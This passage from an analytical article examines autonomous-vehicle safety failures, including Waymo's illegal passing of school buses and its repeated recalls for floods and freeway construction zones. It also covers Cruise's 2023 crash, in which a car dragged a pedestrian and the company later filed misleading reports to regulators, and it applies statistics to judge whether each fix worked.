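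This cannot explain later violations. On 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, a Waymo car passed a bus while students were boarding. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief says in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. On 19 December, a car slowed but did not stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*.

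In early December the district had tried to help by lending Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transport director as saying that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five of them after the fix had reached every car.

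Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service during school hours, saying it believed its updates were sufficient. The district was asking for a lot, since its two windows total more than eight hours a day. Koopman suggested narrower restrictions. Waymo could avoid school bus stops at their scheduled times, treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, or put safety drivers back in cars that operate near school buses.

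A safety driver would probably have prevented many of these violations, because a person has plenty of time to intervene when a car sets off from a standstill. A car accelerating gently, at 1.5 m/s², takes about 3.7 seconds to cover the first 10 metres, three times as long as California's test drivers took to react on average.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The violation of 12 January 2026 did involve a human supervisor, who was in another state. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

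Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past, and a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The Waymo drove on past the extended stop arms, and the car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The car had already stopped, as the law required, and could have stayed there until the bus left, so nobody was short of time. It then drove on illegally because of the worker's answer.

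The NTSB has not explained the mistake. A brief look might have missed the strobing lights, which are dark part of the time, but not the stop arms. Passing traffic may also have made it look as if the bus was not loading. More training can only make such errors rarer, but Waymo could also reduce the harm they do. A worker who wrongly answers yes delays the car by perhaps a minute, while one who wrongly answers no may send it past a child. It would make sense for the car to treat the two answers differently, for example by staying put after a no until its own sensors detect that the stop arms are folded away. Asking a second worker would help less, because both would see the same pictures.

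Nearly six weeks earlier, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what part remote assistance plays around stopped school buses and who decides that a car may proceed. This was part of the first question in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December.

### Why the violations continued

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the November 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an online outlet's reading of the filing, quotes NHTSA as finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified, the total number of which is confidential, happened after 17 November 2025.

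The fix may have reduced incidents even if most of them came after it, because the two periods differ in length. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before the fix and 21 in the twelve months after it. Most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by nearly three quarters. Without the total and the dates, outsiders cannot tell how closely the real figures match this example.

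The public cases do not account for NHTSA's majority either. Austin had 19 before the end of the rollout and five in the two months after it. So either NHTSA knows of later incidents that were not public by mid-January, or it counted differently. Bot Mutiny notes that the filing lists only eight Austin citations but could not explain why. The eight may be the citations issued after the fix, which would fit the five known by mid-January and a few more by March.

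The violations probably continued because the recall dealt with only one of several causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so by Waymo's count, at least seven of those had another cause. Atlanta's schools had also reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first was in May, it came three months before the software release that Waymo blamed.

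The recall describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then set off too early. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes some cars that did this, but also others that drove past the first stop arm and stopped abruptly beside the bus. Koopman observes that many cars in the videos did not visibly stop or even slow down. A car that fails to slow down has probably not recognised the signals in time, which is a different problem from misjudging what the bus will do.

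Waymo's later actions suggest that it also suspected a recognition problem. In December it worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", a spokesperson told The Independent. On 12 January, the car sent a query about whether the signals were active, which would not have been necessary if it could reliably recognise a flashing bus. None of this proves what caused any particular violation, but three separate kinds of evidence fit a recognition problem better than the fault described in the recall.

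The fix for the original fault may have been incomplete, and the cars may also have had trouble recognising the signals. To tell these problems apart, investigators would need the software's log for each event, which would show whether the car had registered the signals before it moved. NHTSA asked Waymo for that kind of detail in December 2025.

Human error at least partly caused the violation of 12 January. The number of other violations that involved a remote worker is not public. Even if several did, the worker's mistake would not fully explain them, because the car requests help only when its software has not resolved the question itself.

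Fleet growth explains little of the violations after the fix, and it cannot explain why a repaired car would pass a stopped school bus at all. The school bus recall covered 3,067 Waymo cars, and a later recall in April 2026 covered 3,791, according to NHTSA. If Austin's fleet grew at the same pace, that 24% increase would raise violations from 1.5 a week to about 1.9.

Better reporting may have inflated NHTSA's majority, but it does not explain what happened in Austin. Few people were looking for such incidents before the first investigation opened in October 2025, and NHTSA thought it very likely that some had occurred earlier. But Austin's bus cameras recorded throughout the school year, and they had already captured 12 cases by the time the district noticed the pattern in October.

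### Comparing the cars with human drivers

In December 2025 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November updates had raised performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company published neither that rate nor the rate for its own vehicles. By January its spokesperson was claiming only "material improvement".

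Austin's school district mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing stopped school buses between August and early December 2025, according to NewsNation, so Waymo's share was well under 1%. Koopman instead compares violations per car. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars in the city, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers.

That comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because a robotaxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car. Two million miles a week across 2,000 to 3,000 cars is about 650 to 1,000 miles per car, roughly three to four times what a typical private car covers. Adjusting for mileage shrinks Koopman's gap from twelvefold to three- or fourfold. The estimate is still crude, but it does not support the claim that the cars were better than human drivers.

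The district's police also say that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas "The Waymos were not learning", as an assistant chief told The Texas Tribune (2026). The 98% figure is weaker evidence for fines than it sounds, because if only about one driver in a hundred gets a citation in a semester, around 99% of cited drivers would avoid a second one by chance, even if the fine had no effect. The criticism of Waymo is better supported, because all its cars run much the same software and the company could correct every one of them after the first violation, which no fine can do for human drivers.

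A fair comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers would divide each group's violations by the number of times it encountered a stopped school bus. Human drivers might compare poorly, since five of them passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how often each of its cars had encountered one, but no answer appears to be public.

### How long a clear spell has to be

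If violations happen independently and at a steady average rate r, the probability of seeing none in a period t is

P(none) = e^(−rt)

This probability falls to 5% when rt is about 3, so a period without violations is good evidence of improvement once it has lasted about three times the average gap between violations.

Austin ISD put the rate in autumn 2025 at 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, the chance of no violations in two school weeks is e^(−3), or 5%, so two clear school weeks would have been reasonable evidence that the fix had some effect. Waymo had only one, because the rollout ended on Monday 17 November, the following week was Thanksgiving, and a car passed a stopped school bus on Monday 1 December. A single clear school week would happen 22% of the time with no fix.

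Five more violations occurred between the fix and mid-January. Excluding about three weeks of holidays, that period had a little over five school weeks, in which the old rate would have produced about eight violations. Even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing five or fewer. Education Week (2026) puts the district's total at 23 instead of 24, which would mean four violations after the fix and lower that chance to about one in nine. The fix may have helped, but two months of data from Austin are not enough to show it.

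Detecting a partial improvement takes much longer than two weeks. If a fix halved the rate, the district would need about 14 school weeks of data for a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the same level of confidence.

The record since then looks much better. The Straits Times reports that Waymo, in its response to the recall query, said it had received no citations since March 2026. Austin schools were closed over the summer, and *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts* (Aldis, 2026) gives 17 August as the first day of term, so there were roughly 19 school weeks between the end of March and early November. At the old rate, there would have been about 28 violations in that time, and the probability of none would be less than one in a billion. Even at one tenth of that rate, the probability of none would be only about 6%.

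If Waymo's statement is complete, its rate of citations in Austin very probably fell by around 90% or more. Bot Mutiny could not verify the statement. A citation requires a camera or a police officer, so the statement is little evidence about cities whose buses have no cameras. Some of the drop may have come from Waymo's cars meeting fewer buses, for instance because of route changes, rather than behaving better around them. The period without citations began more than three months after the November fix, so it was probably due to later changes, which Waymo describes only as "significant improvements". NHTSA could find both that the recall remedy was inadequate and that the problem has since been largely solved.

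The absence of collisions is much weaker evidence of safety than an absence of citations would be. Waymo reported in the recall that the fault had caused no collisions and that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. But Austin's 24 cases and Atlanta's six make only 30 known passes. Even if one pass in ten ended in a collision, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing none in 30. The real risk is surely far below one in ten, given how well the cars usually detect pedestrians. But a child may step out from behind a school bus, and in Santa Monica a car travelling at 17 mph could not stop for a child who stepped out in much the same way.

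The same test is impractical for rare events. If a type of crash happens once per 100 million miles, Waymo would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to be 95% confident that a fix had reduced the rate. At two million miles a week, that would take almost three years, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

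## Other Waymo recalls: which failures came back

Waymo has also recalled its software over problems rarer than passing stopped school buses, such as hitting a badly towed truck or driving into a flooded road. Most involved too few events for a statistical test, but the recall filings and later reports show how long each fault lasted and whether it came back.

| Failure | First known event | Interim measure | Fix installed | Did it return? |
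| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 4 December 2022 | None listed | 7 November to 26 December 2024 | Probably, in July 2025 |
| Hitting a towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | None listed | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 | Unknown |
| Hitting a utility pole | 21 May 2024 | None listed | 29 May to 6 June 2024 | Unknown |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Limits on freeway driving in April and again in May | 16 to 29 June 2026 | Yes, in October and November 2026 |
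| Driving into floodwater | 20 April 2026 | Limits by weather and place, from the same day | Still in development when Waymo filed in May 2026 | Yes, in May 2026, under the interim limits |
| Disobeying an officer directing traffic | 8 May 2026 | None reported | Mid-September to 6 November 2026 | Too early to tell |

The filings on the pickup and the pole contain no data from after the fixes. Both situations are so rare that even a long period without a repeat would be weak evidence that the fixes worked.

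### Two cars and one truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a shared centre turn lane, towing a pickup that faced backwards. The pickup was at an angle and stuck out into the lane to the right. A driverless Waymo approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

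Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a prediction error. A towed vehicle normally follows the one pulling it, but this pickup stayed out of line, and the software may have wrongly predicted where it would go. Uber's software made a broadly similar mistake in Tempe. The consequences in Phoenix were minor. Both Waymos were empty, according to CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024), and they were moving only slightly faster than the pickup.

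The second collision shows how faults in a fleet differ from human error. If one human driver in a hundred would misjudge such a pickup and hit it, the chance that the next two drivers both hit it would be one in 10,000, because one driver's mistake doesn't make the next driver's more likely. Two Waymos run the same program, so if the first hits the pickup, a second approaching in the same way probably will too.

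Several minutes may be enough time to warn other cars, though it is far too little to analyse a crash and rewrite software. After any contact, a system could automatically send nearby cars the location and a description of the object, and make them keep clear of it until a person had looked at the recording. Waymo doesn't mention such a measure in its filing. Its remedy was a software update, which it began installing nine days after the collisions and had installed in all 444 affected cars by 12 January. It filed the recall five weeks later.

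### How quickly a repair reaches every car

Waymo's cars share a program, so all of them can benefit from one car's crash. A human driver who hits a pole may become more careful, but other drivers learn nothing from it. After a Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024, the company corrected its whole fleet of 672 cars in 16 days.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the unusual combination of conditions that crash required. The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", the pole was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear. Waymo changed both the software and the map, so if the software misjudges another pole, the mapped edge may still keep the car from hitting it.

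Installing the software took 5 days for the pole, 13 for the construction zones, 23 for the towed pickup and 49 for the gates. The claim that a fleet learns within days therefore holds only in the best case, and it leaves out the time needed to recognise a problem and write the repair. For gates and chains, those two steps took 23 months from the first known collision. Waymo's cars had 16 such collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The last was on 11 December 2024, during the rollout, so that car may still have had the old software.

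The disadvantage is that every car has the same fault until the repair arrives. If a situation arises once per million miles, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 77 years, so most people who would handle it badly never find out. A fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, would meet it about twice a week. This helps engineers discover the fault quickly, but the failure keeps happening while they work on it.

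Waymo claimed only that its gate repair "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. In July 2025, a driverless Waymo in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a parking lot, then moved forward and hit it at 2 mph, according to a crash report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces. This looks like the old failure, though one collision doesn't rule out a large improvement. An incident in Atlanta that April is weaker evidence that the failure came back, because the arm came down on the Waymo while it was following another car through an open gate.

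NHTSA closed its investigation of the gate collisions in July 2025, citing the recall as one reason, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). Waymo did not submit its report of the Los Angeles collision until August.

### Flood limits that came too late

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into Salado Creek, as AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports.

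The car had detected the hazard, so the fault was in how it responded. The filing gives no cause. This is a guess, but Waymo may have wanted its cars to avoid stopping on fast roads.

The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely, while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes this as a software update, but the filing describes only limits on where and when the cars could drive. A car that reached deep water anyway would presumably have behaved as before.

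The limits failed a month later in Atlanta. On 20 May an empty Waymo got stuck in deep water in Midtown. Waymo told CBS News (*Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*) that the storm developed so fast that the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued a warning or advisory. Infobae's *Waymo suspendió el servicio de taxis autónomos en seis ciudades del sur* (2026) recounts that during the same storm, another Waymo carried a newspaper reporter through several flooded streets before it stopped, and she had to order an Uber to get home. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, then in Nashville and four Texas cities.

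Like a takeover request, a weather limit works only if something triggers it early enough. Official warnings cover large areas, while a single low-lying street can flood in minutes. The limits may also have been too narrow, since the recall concerns only higher-speed roads and may not have covered the Atlanta streets.

By November, Waymo was reducing its fleet ahead of bad weather, as it did before a storm in San Francisco on 18 November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) cites the mayor as saying that at least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets. Remote staff took half an hour to move one of them, with a passenger inside, into the right-hand lane.

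It is unclear whether the failure in San Francisco was the same as the one in San Antonio. Videos from San Francisco showed cars stopped in flooded streets and blocking traffic, while the San Antonio car didn't stop when it should have. Stopping too readily is usually safer for the passenger than failing to stop, but it can hold up everyone else, including ambulances.

When forecasters expected more storms the following week, Waymo halted its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A parked fleet cannot drive into floodwater, so the pause should work if it starts early enough, but it doesn't show that the cars handle floods any better.

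### Closed freeway lanes

In the freeway cases, Waymo tried two rounds of limits and a software repair before California intervened. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars recognise and respond to closures.

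On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, said his car sped up through a construction zone while police chased it (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

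Waymo restricted freeway driving again and developed new software, which it installed between 16 and 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave these zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also expanded what remote assistants could do after a car entered a zone, which helps only if the car or somebody watching it detects that it is in one.

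Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and by the autumn its cars were entering closed lanes again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an account of the next recall, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

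California's DMV barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

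The June repair did not eliminate the problem, and the raw counts fell only slightly. Waymo's filings list 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per mile may have fallen more, since Waymo limited freeway driving during part of the spring and expanded its Californian service area in August. Checking this would require the freeway mileage in each period or, better, the number of closures the cars encountered.

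The 13 spring entries happened on three dates, which suggests that several cars made the same mistake at the same place, as with the towed pickup. A closure is easier to deal with than a moving truck because it stays in place. If each day's entries were at a single site, blocking that site on every car's map after the first entry would have prevented ten of the 13. Waymo had four days between the Burlingame entries and the three incidents of 9 November.

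NHTSA had already listed driving into construction zones among the incidents it raised with Waymo in May 2024. It closed its investigation of those incidents in July 2025, citing the recalls over poles and gates, neither of which dealt with construction zones. Waymo began driverless freeway rides in California four months later.

Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Supervision should be more useful when a car enters a closed lane than in Avride's abrupt lane changes, because entering a closed lane does not immediately cause a collision. At 65 mph, a car that enters the lane 300 metres before the first workers takes about 10 seconds to reach them, and an alert safety driver could easily stop in that time.

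### The two recalls of November 2026

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent remedy when it filed, and is keeping its driverless cars off freeways for now. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while this one also covers the sixth, so the newer equipment has apparently not solved the problem.

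The second recall concerns police officers and other emergency workers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed the repair on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On 8 May, a Waymo stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The car moved forward when the intersection appeared clear and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

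A human driver who lost sight of the officer would assume that the instruction still applied. Like Uber's software in Tempe, the Waymo failed to use something it had already detected. Waymo began installing the repair about four months after the crash and finished nearly two months later.

### A long list of rare situations

Waymo made each of these repairs after a failure on the road, which raises the question of whether a company can ever fix every possible failure this way. After the towed-truck recall, CNN pointed out that unusual situations, which engineers call "edge cases", are individually uncommon but occur with some frequency when drivers cover millions of miles a day.

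Whether repairing them one at a time works depends on how many kinds there are. Suppose a fleet has one failure per 100,000 miles, and engineers perfectly repair each kind after its first occurrence. If a given kind arises on average once every m miles, the chance that the fleet has still not met it after M miles is e^(−M/m). The three fleets below start with the same failure rate, but their failures come from lists of different lengths:

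| Kinds of situation | Each arises once per | Kinds repaired after 270 million miles | Failure rate remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100 million miles | 933 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 1 billion miles | 2,366 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 10 billion miles | 2,664 | 97% |

In the last row, more than 2,600 perfect repairs reduce failures by only 3%. Real lists of problems probably contain a few fairly common ones and a great many rare ones. The first repairs would then bring large gains, and later ones much smaller.

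This argument is weakest in assuming that each repair covers only one kind of situation. Waymo's gate repair also covered chains and similar barriers, and a general improvement in recognising obstacles would help with objects no Waymo has yet hit, leaving fewer situations to fix. A car also doesn't need to interpret every scene if it can detect when it can't and stop safely.

However, stopping can itself become a problem when many cars do it at once, because they can block a city's roads. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that a power outage in San Francisco left Waymos standing in the middle of the streets in December 2025, and that at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026.

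The failures that came back at Waymo involved roadworks and heavy rain, which are ordinary conditions and do not fit the picture of an endless list of freak events very well. The difficulty seems to be that each takes many forms, from a sign on a ramp to a line of cones or a moving police roadblock, and a repair for one form does not necessarily cover the others.

### Fewer injuries overall

The fleet's overall record is the best reply to the rare-situations argument. Waymo calculates that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the 82% figure compares them with similar human driving and covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

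A difference this large over that distance is very unlikely to be due to chance. If comparable human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, an illustrative rate, they would have had 1,080 over the same distance, compared with about 194 for Waymo's cars. Waymo chose the comparison, and a different one could change the result. But Waymo's estimate of the human rate would have to be more than five times too high for its cars to have no advantage.

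Rare situations have therefore not made Waymo's cars more dangerous than human drivers overall. People handle some unusual scenes better, but they also crash in ordinary conditions because they drive drunk, tired or distracted. A company can greatly reduce injuries even if its cars never handle every rare situation correctly.

The 82% figure is almost no help in judging whether a particular repair worked. The collisions with the pickup, the pole and the gates injured nobody, and neither did the flood in San Antonio, where the car happened to be empty. If those failures had continued without injuring anyone, the injury rate would have been the same.

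Even a failed repair that injured people could be hard to detect in the overall crash figures. If it caused 27 extra injury crashes over 270 million miles, Waymo's advantage in the example above would fall only from 82% to about 80%. Workers in a closed lane could face a serious danger that barely affects the average, so California's ban is compatible with Waymo's cars being much safer than human drivers overall.

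The figures also end too early to test the latest repairs. Waymo finished installing the construction-zone software on 29 June 2026, so the data contain almost no driving with it. They also combine many software versions, including those with the faults that Waymo later repaired.

A falling crash rate would be better evidence that Waymo's updates together make the cars safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports an analysis of federal data that found crashes per million miles had fallen, although the number of accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. Part of the fall could come from a change in where the cars drive. Freeways have no crossing traffic and usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so adding freeway miles can lower the average even if the software hasn't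 improved.

Before California's DMV considers letting driverless Waymos back onto freeways, it wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

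## Cruise's 2023 crash and the rules on reporting incidents

Regulators can judge a repair only if the company tells them fully what went wrong. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, failed to do that in October 2023, after one of its driverless cars ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) later published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, which wrote a technical annex. The annex is heavily redacted, as Stanford CIS (2024) notes, but the two documents still show what the car did, to within a fraction of a second, and what the company knew hour by hour.

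### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman began to cross there against her signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines from the two documents. These are the main events, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

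| Seconds | Car's speed (mph) | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk. The car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The car starts to brake and steer away |
| 0 | 18.6 | The car's front bumper hits her |
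| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | The car sets off again with her underneath |
| 5.8 | – | The software notices that the wheels are turning unevenly and begins a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

Once the pedestrian had landed in the Cruise car's lane, no human could have stopped the car in time. Exponent estimates that a driver takes 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to an expected hazard, and only 0.78 seconds were left before impact. The software took about half a second to react, but to miss her completely, it would have had to order braking the instant she landed.

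The car had a better opportunity to react when the Nissan hit her. Exponent wrote in its summary that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the first. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that the last moment for braking came more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide.

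Exponent also thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allows 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, which is more than the 2.9 seconds available. Adding the two overstates the time lost to braking, as the NTSB also did for Tempe. A driver had about 2.3 seconds to react and still stop in time. One who reacted to the first collision in 2 seconds would have stopped, one who took 2.5 would have hit her at about 10 mph or less, and one who took 3 would not have braked before impact. Exponent's conclusion may still be right for many drivers, some of whom would not have noticed the first collision, but the margin is much smaller than the report implies.

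Koopman also criticises the car for more than doubling its speed earlier, while a pedestrian was crossing its lane. The software predicted with confidence that she would be out of the lane before the car reached her, and she was. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to respond when she came back into the lane.

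### Why the car set off again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over, partly based on where the impact was. It located the impact using the object's last tracked position. The woman was lying so close to the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

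Because of a second error, this decision then led the car to move. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map had the edge of that lane wrongly labelled, so the software searched for a better place to stop. The car could have driven up to 100 feet, but the woman's body was holding back a wheel, and the mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a stop after 20 feet. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

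A safety driver could probably have prevented the dragging. The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second, but 1.83 seconds passed between the impact and the car moving again. Test drivers in California take 1.14 seconds on average to intervene. Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, had no such chance. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. One later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps, and another saw the car pulling over. Their video was slightly delayed, and by the time either could have understood the scene and acted, the car was probably slowing down by itself.

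Koopman proposes that after any collision, a car should wait for remote staff before it moves. This would briefly block a lane, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise's cars obstructing traffic. But on a city street at 9:30 p.m., checking under the car is worth a minute's delay. On a freeway the choice would be harder, because other vehicles might hit the stopped car.

### What Cruise knew and whom it told

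The remote staff had seen the car move but had classed the crash as a minor collision, and the company's crisis team in San Francisco didn't learn of the dragging from them. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the data held in Arizona that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees. A link to the full 45-second video followed at 6:28 a.m. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company began briefing officials that day.

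| Who | When on 3 October | What Cruise told them about the dragging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m. | Nothing. The video failed before that point, and a full copy followed at 1:40 p.m. |
| California DMV | 11:30 a.m. | Nothing in words. People disagree about which video played and how much of it was visible. A copy followed on 13 October |
| City police, fire and transport officials | 3:30 p.m. | They saw the full video, asked about the dragging and discussed it |
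| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | By phone | Nothing. It received a full account on 19 October |
| Journalists | Into the afternoon | Nothing. They saw a video without the dragging, and some were told that the car had stopped immediately |

Cruise chose to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. In notes for the NHTSA meeting, staff called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", but they did not raise it when the video failed. Senior managers were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car and left out the Nissan.

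The written report was worse, because a poor internet connection cannot explain why it left out the dragging. NHTSA asked on its form for a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging wrote a draft that omitted it, and a company lawyer and the communications director approved the draft. In an update ten days later, Cruise repeated the same account and stated there was nothing new. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

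Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. It had not interviewed the regulators, and the two remote workers whose accounts are quoted above did not speak to it. In a 2024 deal with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to influence NHTSA's investigation, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company may accept such a deal partly to avoid a trial, but its admission of criminal responsibility is stronger evidence about the written report than the findings of a law firm it had hired.

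### The repair and the penalties

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Driverless operations continued for another three weeks. Meanwhile, Cruise could have set its cars to stay stopped after every collision until a person had reviewed the video, but no such step appears in the published documents.

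Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers the software in 950 cars. Before filing it, engineers spent about three weeks searching past driving data and simulating similar situations, which is a better test than Uber's replay of a single crash. They then changed the collision-detection software, and Cruise reported that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. The recall doesn't address the car's failure to anticipate the first collision or its acceleration towards the crosswalk.

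Nobody knows whether the repair would have worked on the road. Cruise installed it in its supervised test cars but never restarted its driverless service. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had driven just over five million miles before this crash, its first to injure a pedestrian. If the true rate was one such crash per five million miles, Cruise would have needed to drive about 15 million more miles without another to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

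The official penalties were small by comparison with the loss of the business:

| Date | Authority | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | California DMV | Immediate suspension of driverless permits |
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution |

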